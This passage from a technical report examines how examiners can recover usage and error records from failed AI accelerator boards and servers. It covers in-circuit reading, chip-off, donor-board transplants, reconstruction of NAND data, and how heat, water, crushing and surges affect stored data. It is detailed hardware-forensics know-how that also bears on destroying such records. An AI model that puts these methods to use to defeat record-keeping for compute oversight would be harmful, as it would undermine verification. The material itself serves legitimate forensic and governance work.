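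Power is harder to manage because the line that feeds the memory usually feeds other parts as well. Janushkevich advises limiting the current and stopping if it rises too high. If another chip starts up and uses the memory, the examiner can hold that chip in reset or disable its clock. The wires have to be short because long ones distort fast signals. If the first attempt fails, the examiner can remove the wires and solder them again, which is much easier than removing and replacing the chip.

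A dead accelerator won't produce startup signals to watch, so the examiner could find the right contacts on a working board and use the same ones on the dead board. The two boards should have the same part number, not just the same model name. Anyone who runs a large cluster has plenty of working boards to compare.

In-circuit reading did well in the most recent trial, reported in *AI-Assisted ISP and Chip-Off Forensic Framework for Damaged Android Devices* (Rzayeva, Alibek and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered 18 phones that ordinary methods couldn't read because of water, impacts, short circuits, startup failures or forgotten PINs. The researchers used in-circuit reading on phones that drew a steady current, had reachable contacts and connected to the reader without retries. They used chip-off when they found a short circuit or severe corrosion, or when the connection failed three times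 in a row.

The researchers read nine phones in circuit, all successfully. The paper gives the method a success rate of 72%, which doesn't match its list of phones. The nine successes are encouraging, but the researchers used the method only on boards in fairly good condition. An in-circuit read took 1.5 hours on average. The researchers read the memory of eight of the 18 phones again at least 48 hours later and got an identical copy each time.

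Examiners can also read memory through JTAG, a test port on some processors that factories use to check a board's connections. *Forensic Data Recovery from Flash Memory* (Breeuwsma, de Jongh and colleagues, 2007) describes the method, in which the port controls the processor's pins while the core is disabled. The examiner loads a pattern that puts a memory address and a read command on the pins, then captures the signals on the pins to collect the data the memory returns. Repeating this for every address copies the whole memory chip.

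This method is slow, and manufacturers often leave the test pads unmarked. According to NIST's *CFTT* (2019), a presentation on the US standards institute's tests of forensic tools, it needs a powered board and a processor as well as the memory. A burned-out AI chip would therefore probably rule it out. When the method works, it seems to return the same data as chip-off. NIST used both on four older Android phones and found the user data mostly consistent, with small differences that it attributed to the analysis software.

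### Repairing the board

If one failed part stops a board from starting, replacing it can make the record readable with normal software. To find the part, a technician measures the resistance of each supply line to look for a short, then locates the cause, often with a thermal camera. The examiner should copy the flash in circuit before the repair, because a bad repair could send too much voltage into the flash. Even if the repair works, the driver will resume updating the InfoROM, including the running-time counter, once the board starts.

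Technicians in China repair large numbers of data-center GPUs. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes around a dozen firms that mostly fix H100s, along with A100s and other chips. One firm in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month and tests its repairs in a room that can hold 256 servers. It charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. Another says it can repair up to 200 a month, for about 10% of the GPU's original price. The work includes finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and GPU memory.

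The report gives no success rate and doesn't mention stored data. The firms spoke anonymously about their own business, and NVIDIA's spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". But a firm could hardly sell hundreds of repairs a month if most of the boards still didn't work afterward, so at least some failed H100s and A100s must be repairable. An examiner should be able to read a repaired board's InfoROM in the usual way unless the repair involved replacing the flash.

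Industry sources in the same report said an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. That suggests GPU problems are far more frequent than at Delta, the academic supercomputer where operators replaced fewer than 1% of GPUs a year. The gap may partly reflect heavier use, since some of the GPUs in China have run around the clock for years. Many faults that need repair also would not leave a board dead.

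These firms exist partly because US export rules stop NVIDIA from repairing or replacing restricted GPUs in China. Elsewhere, NVIDIA usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years. An operator outside China may therefore have sent a dead board back to NVIDIA before an inspector asks to see it.

Two repairs of consumer graphics cards show how small the fault can be. Nasir (2026) reports in *Ingenious father fixes dead RTX 3070 with a jerry-rigged capacitor* that one salvaged capacitor, a part that smooths the power supply, revived a dead card. In *RTX 5060 Ti survives car crash after being bent in half*, Nasir (2026) describes a bent card that worked fully again after somebody resoldered one memory chip. These repairs made the news because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often such repairs work.

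### Moving the memory to a donor board

If the board is beyond repair, the examiner can move its memory chip to a working board of the same type. TrustedSec's *Hands On with Chip Off Non-Volatile Memory* describes a USB drive that a suspect had crushed to destroy evidence. The author, who had only moderate soldering experience, moved the flash chip to an identical drive using a hot-air tool that cost about $30 and a microscope that cost less than $40.

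The author warmed the board with air at 125 °C and mixed an alloy into the solder to lower its melting point, then lifted out the loosened chip with a ball of poster putty on a stick. After cleaning the contacts, the author soldered the chip to the donor drive at 280 °C and touched up the joints by hand. The file system was intact, and files could be copied from it. The main dangers were overheating the chip and bending its pins.

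NVIDIA hasn't published the full format of the InfoROM on its accelerators, but its software might be able to decode the record if examiners transplant the data to a donor board. This might fail if the driver or a security chip detects that the stored identity doesn't match the GPU. A record encrypted with a key from the old board would be unreadable unless examiners also moved the chip holding the key.

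For small flash chips, a safer version of this method is to copy the old chip's contents to a blank chip and solder the copy onto the donor board. If the soldering goes wrong or the driver changes the data, the original is unharmed and the examiner can make another copy.

### Removing the chip and reading it

In chip-off, the examiner removes the memory chip and reads it in separate equipment, which works even if the rest of the board is dead. Breeuwsma and colleagues melt the solder with hot air and lift the chip with a vacuum gripper. They then clean the contacts and put the chip in a socket connected to a reader. Many memory chips have balls of solder underneath, which are uneven after removal. An examiner can rebuild them, but Breeuwsma and colleagues prefer a socket with spring-loaded pins, which avoids further handling of the chip.

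The largest published count of chip-off results comes from a police-support laboratory in Utah. *Chip-off Success Rate Analysis Comparing Temperature and Chip Type* (Ence, Runs Through and Cantrell, 2019) covers 259 chips from phones that law enforcement had seized across the US. The examiners warmed each chip to about 82 °C to drive out moisture, then heated it until the solder and any glue loosened. They could read 245 of the chips, or 95%.

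Removal temperature didn't explain the failures. It averaged 221.6 °C both for the chips that could be read and for those that couldn't. But with only 14 failures, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 °C lower to 11 °C higher, so the study could have missed a modest effect. It also doesn't show that heat is harmless, because the examiners heated every chip only as much as they needed to and had no unheated chips for comparison. Ence and colleagues cite experiments in which desoldering heat added bit errors.

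The study's comparison of chip types is less informative than its title suggests. The average removal temperature was 222.3 °C for 186 eMMC chips and 218.4 °C for 36 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study doesn't give a separate success rate for each type. It also counts any chip the equipment could read as a success, even if encryption made the contents useless.

In the 2026 trial, Rzayeva and colleagues used chip-off on nine phones and got eight full copies and one partial copy. That fits the Utah figure, though nine phones are too few to support a firm conclusion. Each extraction took 3.8 hours on average. In separate heating trials, the researchers successfully removed seven of eight eMMC chips but only five of seven UFS chips, a newer type with more tightly packed contacts. When the heat was too low, chips stayed partly attached and their contacts tore off.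 Too much heat warped the board.

The researchers read every memory more than once to check for errors. Of the 18 phones, 15 gave matching copies on the first two reads and two needed a third read. The last phone never gave matching copies because its memory was deteriorating. At least 11 phones were encrypted, so even a perfect copy might not be readable.

An accelerator's flash chip should be easier to remove and clean than a phone's memory, because it typically has about eight contacts instead of 150 or more. Heating it may be harder, because accelerator boards are large and thick, with many layers of copper that carry heat away from the solder. Breeuwsma and colleagues note that a board's thickness and number of layers affect the heat needed to remove a chip, and they recommend practicing on another board of the same model.

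Examiners can also remove a chip without heat. They turn the board over and mill away the material behind the chip, or sand it away on a wet polishing wheel. Ence and colleagues cite 30 to 60 minutes for milling and 15 to 30 minutes for hot removal. Milling adds no heat-related errors, but it destroys that part of the board, and a small slip can cut into the chip.

### Reconnecting the silicon inside the package

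A memory chip is a piece of silicon in a protective package. Hair-thin wires usually connect the silicon to the outside contacts. A blow or a surge can break these wires without harming the silicon, and then no chip reader can detect the chip.

A laboratory can reach the silicon by dissolving part of the package with acid or removing it with a laser. It then attaches new wires or touches the silicon's connection pads with microscopic probes. If the silicon isn't cracked and its circuits still work, the laboratory can read it like any other chip. On some USB drives and memory cards, which seal the controller and flash in one block, scraping off the surface coating is enough to expose usable contacts.

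A slip with the acid or laser can destroy the silicon, so examiners may get only one attempt. Nobody seems to have published a success rate for repairing small flash chips this way. On an accelerator, examiners would need this method only if the chip storing the record had failed, which should be much rarer than failure of the AI chip or its power supply.

### Turning a raw copy into a log entry

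Small NOR flash and EEPROM chips are the easiest to read because they return bytes unscrambled and in the order software addressed them. The examiner only has to know the format, which is public for AMD's bad-page table.

The "AMDR" tag at the head of the table appears in a raw copy as "RDMA", because the driver stores the lowest byte of each number first. Suppose an examiner finds this invented 24-byte record in the table:

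`02 03 D0 29 B5 69 00 00 00 00 40 3C 2B 1A 00 00 05 01 C7 41 2F 00 00 00`

The driver code divides it as follows.

| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02 | Error that the hardware couldn't correct |
| 2 | 03 | Memory bank 3 |
| 3–10 | D0 29 B5 69 00 00 00 00 | Time of the record |
| 11–16 | 40 3C 2B 1A 00 00 | Address of the error |
| 17 | 05 | Memory channel 5 |
| 18 | 01 | Memory controller 1 |
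| 19–24 | C7 41 2F 00 00 00 | Retired page |

To read the time, the examiner reverses the bytes to get the hexadecimal number 69B529D0, which is 1,773,480,400 in decimal. The driver counts seconds from the start of 1970, so this is 09:26:40 UTC on March 14, 2026. The retired page is 2F41C7, or 3,097,031 in decimal. The decoded log entry reads: "March 14, 2026, 09:26:40 UTC: uncorrectable memory error in bank 3, channel 5; page 3,097,031 retired."

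An examiner would have to work out NVIDIA's format by experiment. The examiner could copy the flash of a working board, run the driver for exactly an hour, and copy the flash again. A number that has risen by about 3,600 is probably the running-time counter, in seconds. Breeuwsma and colleagues used a similar approach on phones and USB drives. They stored known data on a reference device and looked for it in the raw copy.

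### eMMC and raw NAND

Some management controllers keep their logs on an eMMC chip, which combines NAND flash with a built-in controller that corrects errors and tracks where data is stored. A reader connected to the eMMC's controller receives ordinary numbered blocks, as it would from a hard drive. But the eMMC's controller can move data whenever the chip has power, so the examiner should switch it on as few times as possible. If that controller fails, the examiner has to bypass it to reach the flash.

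In an SSD, the controller and the flash are separate chips, so an examiner who reads the flash directly has to reconstruct the controller's work. The first step is to copy each flash chip completely. Ordinary chip readers often skip blocks that the manufacturer or controller has marked as bad, which shifts all the data after them out of place. Breeuwsma and colleagues therefore built their own reader that copies every block.

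The examiner next works out the page layout. In the older chips in the study, a typical page has 2,048 bytes of data and 64 spare bytes, and 64 pages form a block. The spare bytes can hold error-correcting codes and a number that shows where the data belongs. To repair wrong bits, the examiner needs to know which error-correcting code the controller used. Those chips could correct one wrong bit per page, while modern drives use much stronger and more complicated codes.

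Many newer controllers also scramble the data, because long runs of identical bits make NAND less reliable. They flip some of the bits according to a fixed, random-looking sequence. If a page originally contained only zeros, its scrambled form is the sequence itself. An examiner who finds such a page can use it to unscramble other pages that share the sequence.

Last, the examiner has to rebuild the flash translation layer, the controller's map from the addresses a computer uses to physical locations in the flash. Breeuwsma and colleagues give an example from a Samsung phone. The spare bytes after one piece of data include `5C 35 00`. These bytes in reverse order make the hexadecimal number 355C, which is 13,660 in decimal, so the data belongs in sector 13,660. The next spare area contains `5D 35 00`, for sector 13,661. Sorting all the pieces by these numbers restores the file system.

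Several pieces may have the same sector number. Flash can't overwrite old data in place, so the controller writes each new version somewhere else and erases the old one later. On the Samsung phone, the current version is in the block with the highest version number. The older versions can be valuable too. In one criminal case, Breeuwsma and colleagues found 1,464 versions of one video folder's listing. A frequently updated log could leave many old copies in the same way. If NVIDIA's InfoROM also writes new copies without immediately erasing the old ones, an examiner might find several past values of the running-time counter as well as the latest.

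Each type of controller can arrange data differently. Breeuwsma and colleagues collected 45 USB drives and found 24 types of controller from 16 manufacturers. The drives were simple devices from 2007, and most had no system for spreading wear. A modern SSD divides its data among many flash chips, constantly moves it, and may encrypt all of it. Reconstructing that data from raw copies of the chips takes far more work, and is impossible if the data is encrypted and the key is gone.

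### When a drive or the management controller is dead

An examiner needs to take one of the host's SSDs apart only if the drive has failed as well as the accelerator.

If an SSD's power circuit has failed, repairing it may make the whole drive work again. If the controller chip has burned out, the examiner can move the flash chips to an identical drive, or copy each chip's contents and reconstruct the data. Moving or copying the chips usually won't recover the data if the controller held an encryption key.

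In other cases the controller works but can't load its own firmware or address map. It then locks itself, and the drive may appear under the wrong name or with a capacity of zero. The data is often still in the flash. Recovery companies can start some controllers in a service mode, typically by connecting two points on the board during power-up. They then load a small program that rebuilds the map and reads the flash through the controller, which also corrects errors and decrypts the data. This works only for controllers the companies have analyzed, and a mistaken command could erase the flash.

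Flash memory wears out gradually because each erase slightly damages the insulation that holds charge in the cells. Ence and colleagues cite a limit of about 100,000 write-and-erase cycles for flash that stores one bit per cell, and about 3,000 for a type that stores more. As the cells weaken, more bits read back wrongly, until the error-correcting code can't repair a page. An examiner may recover some of those pages by rereading them at slightly different voltages. Some drives stop accepting new data when they reach their wear limit, and certain models won't start again after the next power cut. If a worn drive is still readable, the examiner should copy it before switching it off.

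A dead management controller is usually less of an obstacle, because its logs are often in eMMC or a small flash chip that an examiner can read without removing it from the board. There may also be a spare copy, like the one in the front panel of Dell's XE8545 server.

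## How much heat, water, force or electrical surge can stored data survive?

Removing a memory chip usually means heating it above 200 °C, and the board may already have been through a short circuit, a coolant leak or a fire. Such damage can make data unreadable either by letting charge leak out of the memory cells, which changes the stored bits, or by breaking the solder, package or wires around cells that still hold their charge. Laboratories can often work around a broken connection, but no repair can restore charge that has leaked away.

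Researchers have tested both kinds of damage on phone-type memory, SIM cards, USB drives and vehicle recorders. The results apply best to similar chips in accelerator servers.

### How heat drains stored charge

A typical cell holds between 1,000 and 100,000 electrons behind a layer of oxide about 10 nanometers thick, according to *Retention of data in heat-damaged SIM cards and potential recovery methods* (Jones and Kenyon, 2008). The oxide insulates very well, but electrons still slowly escape through it, whether or not the chip has power. As they escape, the voltage at which the cell's transistor switches on falls, and eventually the reading circuit reads a charged cell as an emptier one. Wear and heat both speed up the leak.

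Engineers estimate the effect of heat with Arrhenius' law, a formula borrowed from chemistry:

t_r = t_b × exp[(Ea / k) × (1/T_r − 1/T_b)]

Here t_b is the time the chip spends at a high temperature T_b, and t_r is the time at a normal temperature T_r that would cause the same loss of charge. Both temperatures are in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273.15. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. The activation energy, Ea, measures how strongly temperature affects the leak. Its value depends on the chip's materials and on how the electrons escape.

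In *Improving the reliability of chip-off forensic analysis of NAND flash memory devices*, Fukami, Ghose and colleagues (2017) applied this formula to chip removal, assuming two minutes at 250 °C and an activation energy of 1.1 electronvolts (eV). For a room at 25 °C, the temperatures are 523.15 and 298.15 kelvins, and their reciprocals differ by 0.0014425. Multiplying by Ea/k, about 12,765, gives 18.41. The exponential of that is about 99 million, so two minutes at 250 °C is equivalent to about 380 years at 25 °C. The paper gives 833 years, which implies a room temperature slightly below 20 °C.

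The answer depends enormously on the activation energy, as this table of calculated values shows.

| Activation energy | Two minutes at 250 °C equals this long at 25 °C | Or this long at 70 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 eV | 1 month | 1.5 days |
| 0.8 eV | 2.5 years | 15 days |
| 1.04 eV | 140 years | 8 months |
| 1.1 eV | 380 years | 1.4 years |

Fukami and colleagues then heated real chips, which multiplied the error rate by an average of 113 in one chip and 38 in the other. From the formula, they had predicted over 100,000 times as many errors as after one day of storage. They estimated that the added errors equaled those from two to five years at room temperature, which would fit an activation energy of about 0.8 eV.

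That estimate is extrapolated from the growth in errors between the first and fourth weeks of storage. Errors accumulate more slowly as time passes, so the true equivalent could be well over five years. The error counts are measurements, so they don't have this problem. An expert who says that desoldering ages a chip by centuries is applying a formula at temperatures far outside the range where anyone has checked it.

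The 70 °C column is useful for accelerators because their flash can spend years close to a hot GPU. If the flash runs at 70 °C, removing it does no more harm than about 1.4 years of ordinary service, at any activation energy in the table. A board that worked for three years at that temperature has already kept its firmware through more harm than removal would cause. The argument is weaker for a cooler board, because at 50 °C and 1.1 eV removal would equal 14 years of service.

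### What desoldering heat does to worn NAND

Fukami and colleagues tested two new NAND chips from different manufacturers, each storing two bits per cell. To simulate light and heavy use, they rewrote groups of blocks between 10 and 4,000 times (the typical rated life is 3,000 rewrites). They filled the blocks with random data, stored the chips at room temperature for up to four weeks, and heated them with a heat gun at 250 °C for two minutes.

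The researchers' error-correcting code could repair up to 40 wrong bits in each kilobyte, a typical capacity for such chips. The table gives the share of pages in which at least one kilobyte had too many errors to repair four weeks after they wrote the data. The last column shows the results with read-retry, which rereads the flash with shifted voltage thresholds.

| Earlier rewrites | Chip A, unheated | Chip A, heated | Chip B, unheated | Chip B, heated | Chip B, heated, with read-retry |
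|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 0% | 84.2% | 0% | 83.6% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 96.9% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 15.9% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49.5% |
| 4,000 | 91.9% | 100% | 0.0065% | 100% | 90.6% |

Heating hardly affected the nearly new cells, but when cells had already been rewritten 300 times, a tenth of their rated life, heating left errors in more than four-fifths of the pages.

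A page that fails this test can still contain a lot of correct data. Chip A's raw bit error rate, the share of bits that read back wrongly before error correction, was 0.56% after 300 rewrites and heating. That is about 46 wrong bits per kilobyte, just over the limit of 40. In an unencrypted text log, about 96% of the characters would still be right, and a person could read most entries. Drive encryption commonly works on 16-byte blocks, and one wrong bit garbles the whole block, so about half of the blocks in an encrypted log would be lost.

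Data also degrades in storage without any heating. In Chip A's unheated blocks that had been rewritten 2,500 times, the share of failed pages rose from 0.9% after one week to 15.9% after four. Fukami and colleagues therefore recommend copying a seized device as soon as possible. Leaving a dead server's drives on a shelf for a year makes recovery harder, at least if the drives are heavily worn.

These results are compatible with the 95% success rate that Ence and colleagues reported for phone chips. That rate counts any chip the equipment could copy as a success, even if some pages had errors. Most of the chips were eMMC, whose controller may use read-retry without the examiner knowing. The examiners also used less heat, about 222 °C on average. With an activation energy of 1.1 eV, charge leaks about four times as fast at 250 °C as at 222 °C.

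In an accelerator server, Fukami and colleagues' results apply mainly to the host's drives and to any NAND in the management controller. An examiner who can read those chips in circuit does not have to heat them.

### How read-retry compensates for lost charge

To read a cell that stores two bits, the chip distinguishes four levels of charge using three reference voltages, each set between two neighboring levels. As charge leaks out, the cells' voltages fall. Some drop below a reference voltage into the range for a lower level, and the chip then reads the wrong bits.

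If most cells have drifted by a similar amount, lowering the reference voltages puts them back between the levels. In the simplest version of read-retry, the examiner lowers the voltages by one step, reads the page again, and checks whether the error-correcting code can now repair it. If it can't, the examiner lowers them another step and tries again.

Fukami and colleagues could use read-retry only on Chip B, which had two undocumented modes that each shifted the read voltages by a fixed amount. On heated blocks with 1,000 earlier rewrites, the better mode cut the raw bit error rate from 1.5% to 0.082%. The error-correcting code could handle up to 0.49%, so every page became readable.

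Read-retry worked less well on worn blocks. Cells leak charge at different rates, and after heavy use their voltage levels spread out until they overlap, so no reference voltage can separate them cleanly. After 2,500 rewrites, about half of the pages still had errors that the error-correcting code couldn't repair. On unheated blocks, both modes usually made the errors worse because they corrected for a shift that had not happened.

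Commercial recovery companies also use read-retry. A presentation at the Flash Memory Summit (2018), an industry conference, includes it in the standard process for chips removed from SSDs. The presentation also recommends removing chips with as little heat as possible, or milling them out. According to a presentation at the same conference (2017), how much charge a chip loses when heated depends on how much it has been used.

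### Current 3D NAND

Drives in current servers mostly use 3D NAND, which stacks memory cells vertically. Most 3D NAND designs store charge in an insulating layer, but the chips that Fukami and colleagues tested stored it on a small, isolated piece of conducting silicon. Their results may therefore not apply to current drives.

In *HeatWatch*, Luo, Ghose and colleagues (2018) measured charge loss in 3D NAND chips with 30 to 40 layers, all of one model from one manufacturer. They found an activation energy of 1.04 eV, with a 95% interval of 1.01 to 1.08. Even across this narrow interval, the time at room temperature that would cause the same charge loss as two minutes at 250 °C ranges from 84 to 270 years.

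The real uncertainty is larger because Luo and colleagues tested their chips only between 0 and 70 °C, and the formula explained 76% of the variation due to temperature within that range. They also note that the activation energy changes with temperature and wear, but extrapolating to 250 °C means assuming it stays constant for another 180 degrees.

Other tests of 3D NAND also used temperatures well below those of soldering. *Flash-Cosmos* (2022) reports tests of 160 chips with 48 layers at 85 °C, a temperature used to speed up aging. *Temperature Impacts on Endurance and Read Disturbs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) covers −30 to 70 °C. Nobody seems to have published a test of current 3D NAND at the temperatures used for chip removal.

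Charge loss is of some concern even at normal temperatures. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) reports that 3D NAND is more prone to it than older flat designs. Much of the loss comes soon after writing, and the rate then levels off. A drive that has been dead for months should therefore be past its fastest losses by the time an examiner receives it.

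Heat can also repair worn flash, which may cause confusion in a dispute. Ray, at Colorado State University, reports that heating worn-out 3D NAND restored about 30% of its endurance and improved its data retention. This helps data written after the heating but doesn't restore charge that has already leaked away.

Heating may also destroy evidence about the data's age. *Bit errors as a source of forensic information in NAND flash memory* (2017) reports that the number of errors on a page is related to how long the page has held its data and how often a controller has read it. An examiner might use this to estimate when a log entry was written, but the heat from desoldering would add more errors.

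### The small flash chip that holds an accelerator's record

An accelerator's InfoROM is probably in a small NOR flash chip, which should tolerate heat better than the NAND in a drive. NOR flash usually stores one bit per cell, so a cell can lose more charge before the chip misreads it. Its cells are also typically larger and hold more electrons. Most of the chip contains firmware that rarely changes, so most of its oxide has little wear. Even the two-bit NAND cells in the table above were almost unaffected by heating after only 10 rewrites.

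Factories often program small flash chips before soldering them to a board, and the soldering oven can reach about 250 °C. The product won't start unless the firmware survives, so this practice is some evidence that data in flash can withstand soldering heat.

The closest laboratory evidence comes from NVISO, a security company that wrote data to new flash chips, heated them, and tried to read the data back. It tested three models of serial NOR flash in 8-pin packages, the type commonly used for firmware, and two models of NAND flash in 48-pin packages.

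Every chip NVISO heated to 300 °C for two minutes remained readable. Under the Arrhenius formula, with an activation energy of 1.1 eV, that treatment is equivalent to about 3,200 years at room temperature. After five minutes at 360 °C, an 8-pin chip had started to melt and was unreadable, but the 48-pin chips still worked. NVISO describes the 8-pin chip's failure as structural damage, so the package may have failed before the stored charge was lost.

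NVISO informally tested a few chips and warns against relying on the results. The NAND models also appear to store one bit per cell, which may explain why they did so much better than the chips Fukami and colleagues tested. For an accelerator, the main gap is that NVISO used new chips with fresh data and did not test NOR flash after years of rewrites.

That matters because the running-time counter may be in the most worn part of the chip. NVIDIA hasn't published how often the driver saves it. Hourly saves to the same cells would use up about 9% of their rated rewrites each year, while the firmware on the same chip might be rewritten only a few times in its life. Heat could therefore damage the counter but leave the firmware intact, although spreading the writes over many cells would reduce the difference in wear.

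Charge loss would also tend to increase the counter's value if it is stored as an ordinary binary number. In NOR flash, an empty cell normally reads as 1 and a charged cell as 0, so leakage turns zeros into ones. In the earlier example, a single wrong bit could change the counter from 34,128,000 seconds to 50,905,216, adding 194 days of use that never happened.

The InfoROM's checksums should reveal an error like this. An examiner could then flip each suspect bit in turn and see which change makes the checksum match. This would probably recover the original number if only one or two bits were wrong, but if many were, several numbers might match the checksum.

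### Fire

A fire exposes chips to higher temperatures than desoldering, and for longer. Jones and Kenyon tested the effect of such heat on twelve SIM card chips, which store data in EEPROM. They removed the plastic around each chip, heated the bare silicon for about ten minutes, and attached new wires to read the data.

Of six chips heated to about 180 °C, every one without mechanical damage could be read without any loss. Of five heated to about 450 °C, one worked briefly and returned data, but most had damage that made rewiring impossible. The only chip heated to 650 °C cracked.

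Jones and Kenyon conclude that data can survive 450 °C. Their conclusion rests on one chip, so it doesn't show how often data survives, but it is informative about the physics. With an activation energy of 1.1 eV, a memory that retains data for 100 years at 25 °C would lose it in about 0.04 seconds at 450 °C. This chip returned data after ten minutes at that temperature, so it must have behaved very differently.

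Jones and Kenyon also used the manufacturer's data to estimate that the flash in a Texas Instruments microcontroller would retain data for 100 years at room temperature, twelve days at 180 °C and about an hour at 450 °C. These times match an activation energy of about 0.6 eV. Microcontroller flash is probably more like an accelerator's NOR flash than a drive's NAND flash is, but the times are calculated, and nobody checked them at 450 °C.

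A study by Binghamton University and the US National Transportation Safety Board gives stronger evidence about moderate fires. The university's release, *Scientists determine how much damage memory devices can take* (2016), describes flash memory heated for three hours at 300 °C or more. The plastic began to break down, but the chips were still readable. With an activation energy of 1.1 eV, three hours at 300 °C would age the data as much as about 290,000 years at room temperature. The release omits error rates and the chips' prior wear, so it doesn't contradict the finding that desoldering adds errors to used NAND.

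A device's location in a burning building greatly affects how hot it gets. Jones and Kenyon cite a test in which researchers burned a furnished house, feeding the fire with gasoline and oil. The temperature peaked at 738 °C and averaged 450 °C at desk height, but never exceeded 166 °C near the floor. In the next room it stayed below about 260 °C at desk height and 50 °C near the floor. Data centers differ from houses in construction and fuel, but servers low in a rack or away from the fire's source should also have a better chance of surviving.

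The parts around a chip can help protect it from heat. Solodov and Solodov (2021), in *Data recovery in a case of fire-damaged Hard Disk Drives*, found that extreme heat could damage the memory in an SSD. But they warn that police often discard hard drives that look badly burned, even though the data may have survived. A laptop's screen and keyboard can shield the drive inside. A server's steel case and an accelerator's large heat sink might delay the heat in the same way.

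An examiner can estimate roughly how hot a board got from its solder. The lead-free solder on most modern boards melts at around 220 °C. If the joints on the flash chip show no sign of melting, the chip probably stayed below that temperature, and the evidence above suggests that its data survived. The chip may have fallen off if the solder melted, so an examiner should collect loose parts from the bottom of the server and the floor before anyone cleans up.

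### Water and corrosion

Water leaves the charge in flash cells alone, so the danger is to the electronics around them.

Tsoi, Hinch and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Event Data Recorder Data in Exposure to High Temperature*, tested vehicle recorders, which save data about a crash. Their main tests covered 27 recorders with plastic, metal or mixed enclosures. They put nine in an oven at 100, 150 or 200 °C, nine under three meters of water, and nine under a press. They could download the data from all 27.

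The underwater group included recorders submerged in distilled, tap and salt water. The researchers dried the recorders in an oven at 65 °C before downloading the data, and the plastic ones needed extra drying. All nine attempts succeeded, which is encouraging, but the 95% interval for the true failure rate still extends to about a third.

These downloads used the recorder's own electronics, so the whole module had to work. Reading only the memory chip should be easier. But unlike the recorders, an accelerator board has no enclosure, and it is often running at high current when coolant leaks.

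The tests also provide little evidence about boards that stay wet for months. Corrosion can eat through a chip's metal legs and, if moisture gets into the package, damage the connections on the silicon. The cells may still hold their charge, but examiners would have to clean the contacts, remove the chip or rebuild the connections. Anyone preserving a wet board should disconnect the power, rinse off salt or coolant with clean water, and dry the board thoroughly before testing it.

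### Crushing and bending

In the crush tests, Tsoi and colleagues pressed on each of nine recorders with a force of 2,500 pounds for five minutes, and all nine could still be read. They then increased the force until the enclosures gave way. Recorders pressed from the top or on the connector could still be read, but pressing from the side damaged internal parts, and the download failed.

The data may have survived even though the download failed. The force may have broken the processor, the connector or a solder joint and left the memory chip intact. In that case, an examiner could have tried in-circuit reading or chip-off.

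The silicon in a small flash chip is only a few millimeters across, and its package is stiff. If an accelerator board bends, the solder joints under the large AI chip are likely to crack before the flash does. A hammer blow that ruins the AI chip can miss the flash. To destroy the record by force, someone has to break the silicon that holds it, and any copies in the server would survive.

*Destroying Flash Memory-Based Storage Devices* (Swanson, 2011) examined how to break flash devices so thoroughly that recovery becomes prohibitively difficult. An SSD has several memory chips, often with several layers of silicon in each, so snapping its circuit board can leave most of the data physically intact.

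In the second part of the Binghamton study, the researchers tried to repair broken wires inside the package. They deliberately damaged memory units and extracted the chips with acid, lasers, plasma or polishing. Lasers worked best, and polishing was simplest. All four methods damaged the wires and left many chips unreadable, but the researchers restored connections by printing them in metallic ink. They concluded that such repairs are possible "provided the chip is intact".

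### Electrical surges

An electrical surge, such as one from a shorted regulator, is more worrying for an accelerator than heat, water or force, but there is less evidence about its effects.

When NVISO read a 3.3-volt chip at 5 volts, or a 1.8-volt chip at 3.3 volts, the chip returned garbage. Writing at the wrong voltage corrupted most of the new data. Once the testers restored the correct voltage, the chips worked normally and the data already stored was unharmed. An examiner who applies the wrong voltage during an in-circuit read should therefore correct it and try again before declaring the data lost.

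NVISO then applied 7 volts to a 3.3-volt NOR chip and destroyed it. The 12-volt input on an accelerator would probably also destroy a flash chip that received it directly.

Another informal experiment had a different result. Hackaday's *This Flash Drive Will Not Self Destruct in Five Seconds* (2023) describes a hobbyist named Walker who was trying to build a self-destructing USB drive. After overvoltage proved unreliable, Walker reversed the polarity of the memory chip's supply. The chip reached 167 °C but survived.

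The two experiments involved only a handful of chips, too few to estimate a failure rate. The outcome of a surge probably depends on its voltage, how much current the supply can deliver, and how long it lasts. A server's power supply can deliver far more current than a USB port, which makes an accelerator's flash more vulnerable than Walker's chip. But a fuse or protection circuit may cut the power within a fraction of a second, and the surge may never reach the flash's supply line.

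Burn marks on the flash memory, a short across its supply pins, or a failed regulator on its supply line would support a claim that a surge destroyed the usage record. Damage only around the AI chip's main regulators would be much weaker evidence.

### Reading charge directly from broken silicon

A chip with burned-out circuits may still hold charge in its memory cells. Jones and Kenyon describe a way to read the cells without using the chip's circuits. A laboratory etches away silicon from the back of the chip until it nearly reaches the cells, then scans them with a microscopic electrical probe that detects the charge in each one. This can work on a fragment of a chip, and engineers have used it to analyze failures in electronics for space missions.

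The method is extremely slow. Preparing the chip can damage cells or make them leak, and the laboratory still has to work out which cell holds which bit. Jones and Kenyon thought that, with further development, it would be suitable for small amounts of data from a SIM card, but not for large flash drives.

*A comprehensive data retrieval and correction approach from 40-nm flash memory* (Zeng, Liu and Gan, 2024) combines selective chemical etching with error correction to retrieve data from a newer type of flash.

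An accelerator's record might be a reasonable target because it is so small. If each cell stores one bit, a 32-bit running-time counter occupies 32 cells and a 24-byte AMD error record occupies 192. The hard part would be finding those cells among the millions on the chip. An examiner could first map the layout on identical working chips by writing known data and locating it under the microscope. This would be a research project for a specialized laboratory, justified only if the record were valuable and no other copy survived.

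## Can a protected record be read once the chip holding its key is dead?

If the data on a memory chip is encrypted, an examiner who has copied every bit correctly still needs the key to read it. That key may be inside the part that failed.

No public document shows NVIDIA or AMD encrypting the usage records now on their boards, and AMD's driver code writes its error table unencrypted. Encryption matters more for the sealed usage logs that AI governance researchers have proposed, and for the host's drives, which companies often encrypt.

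### Signing and encryption

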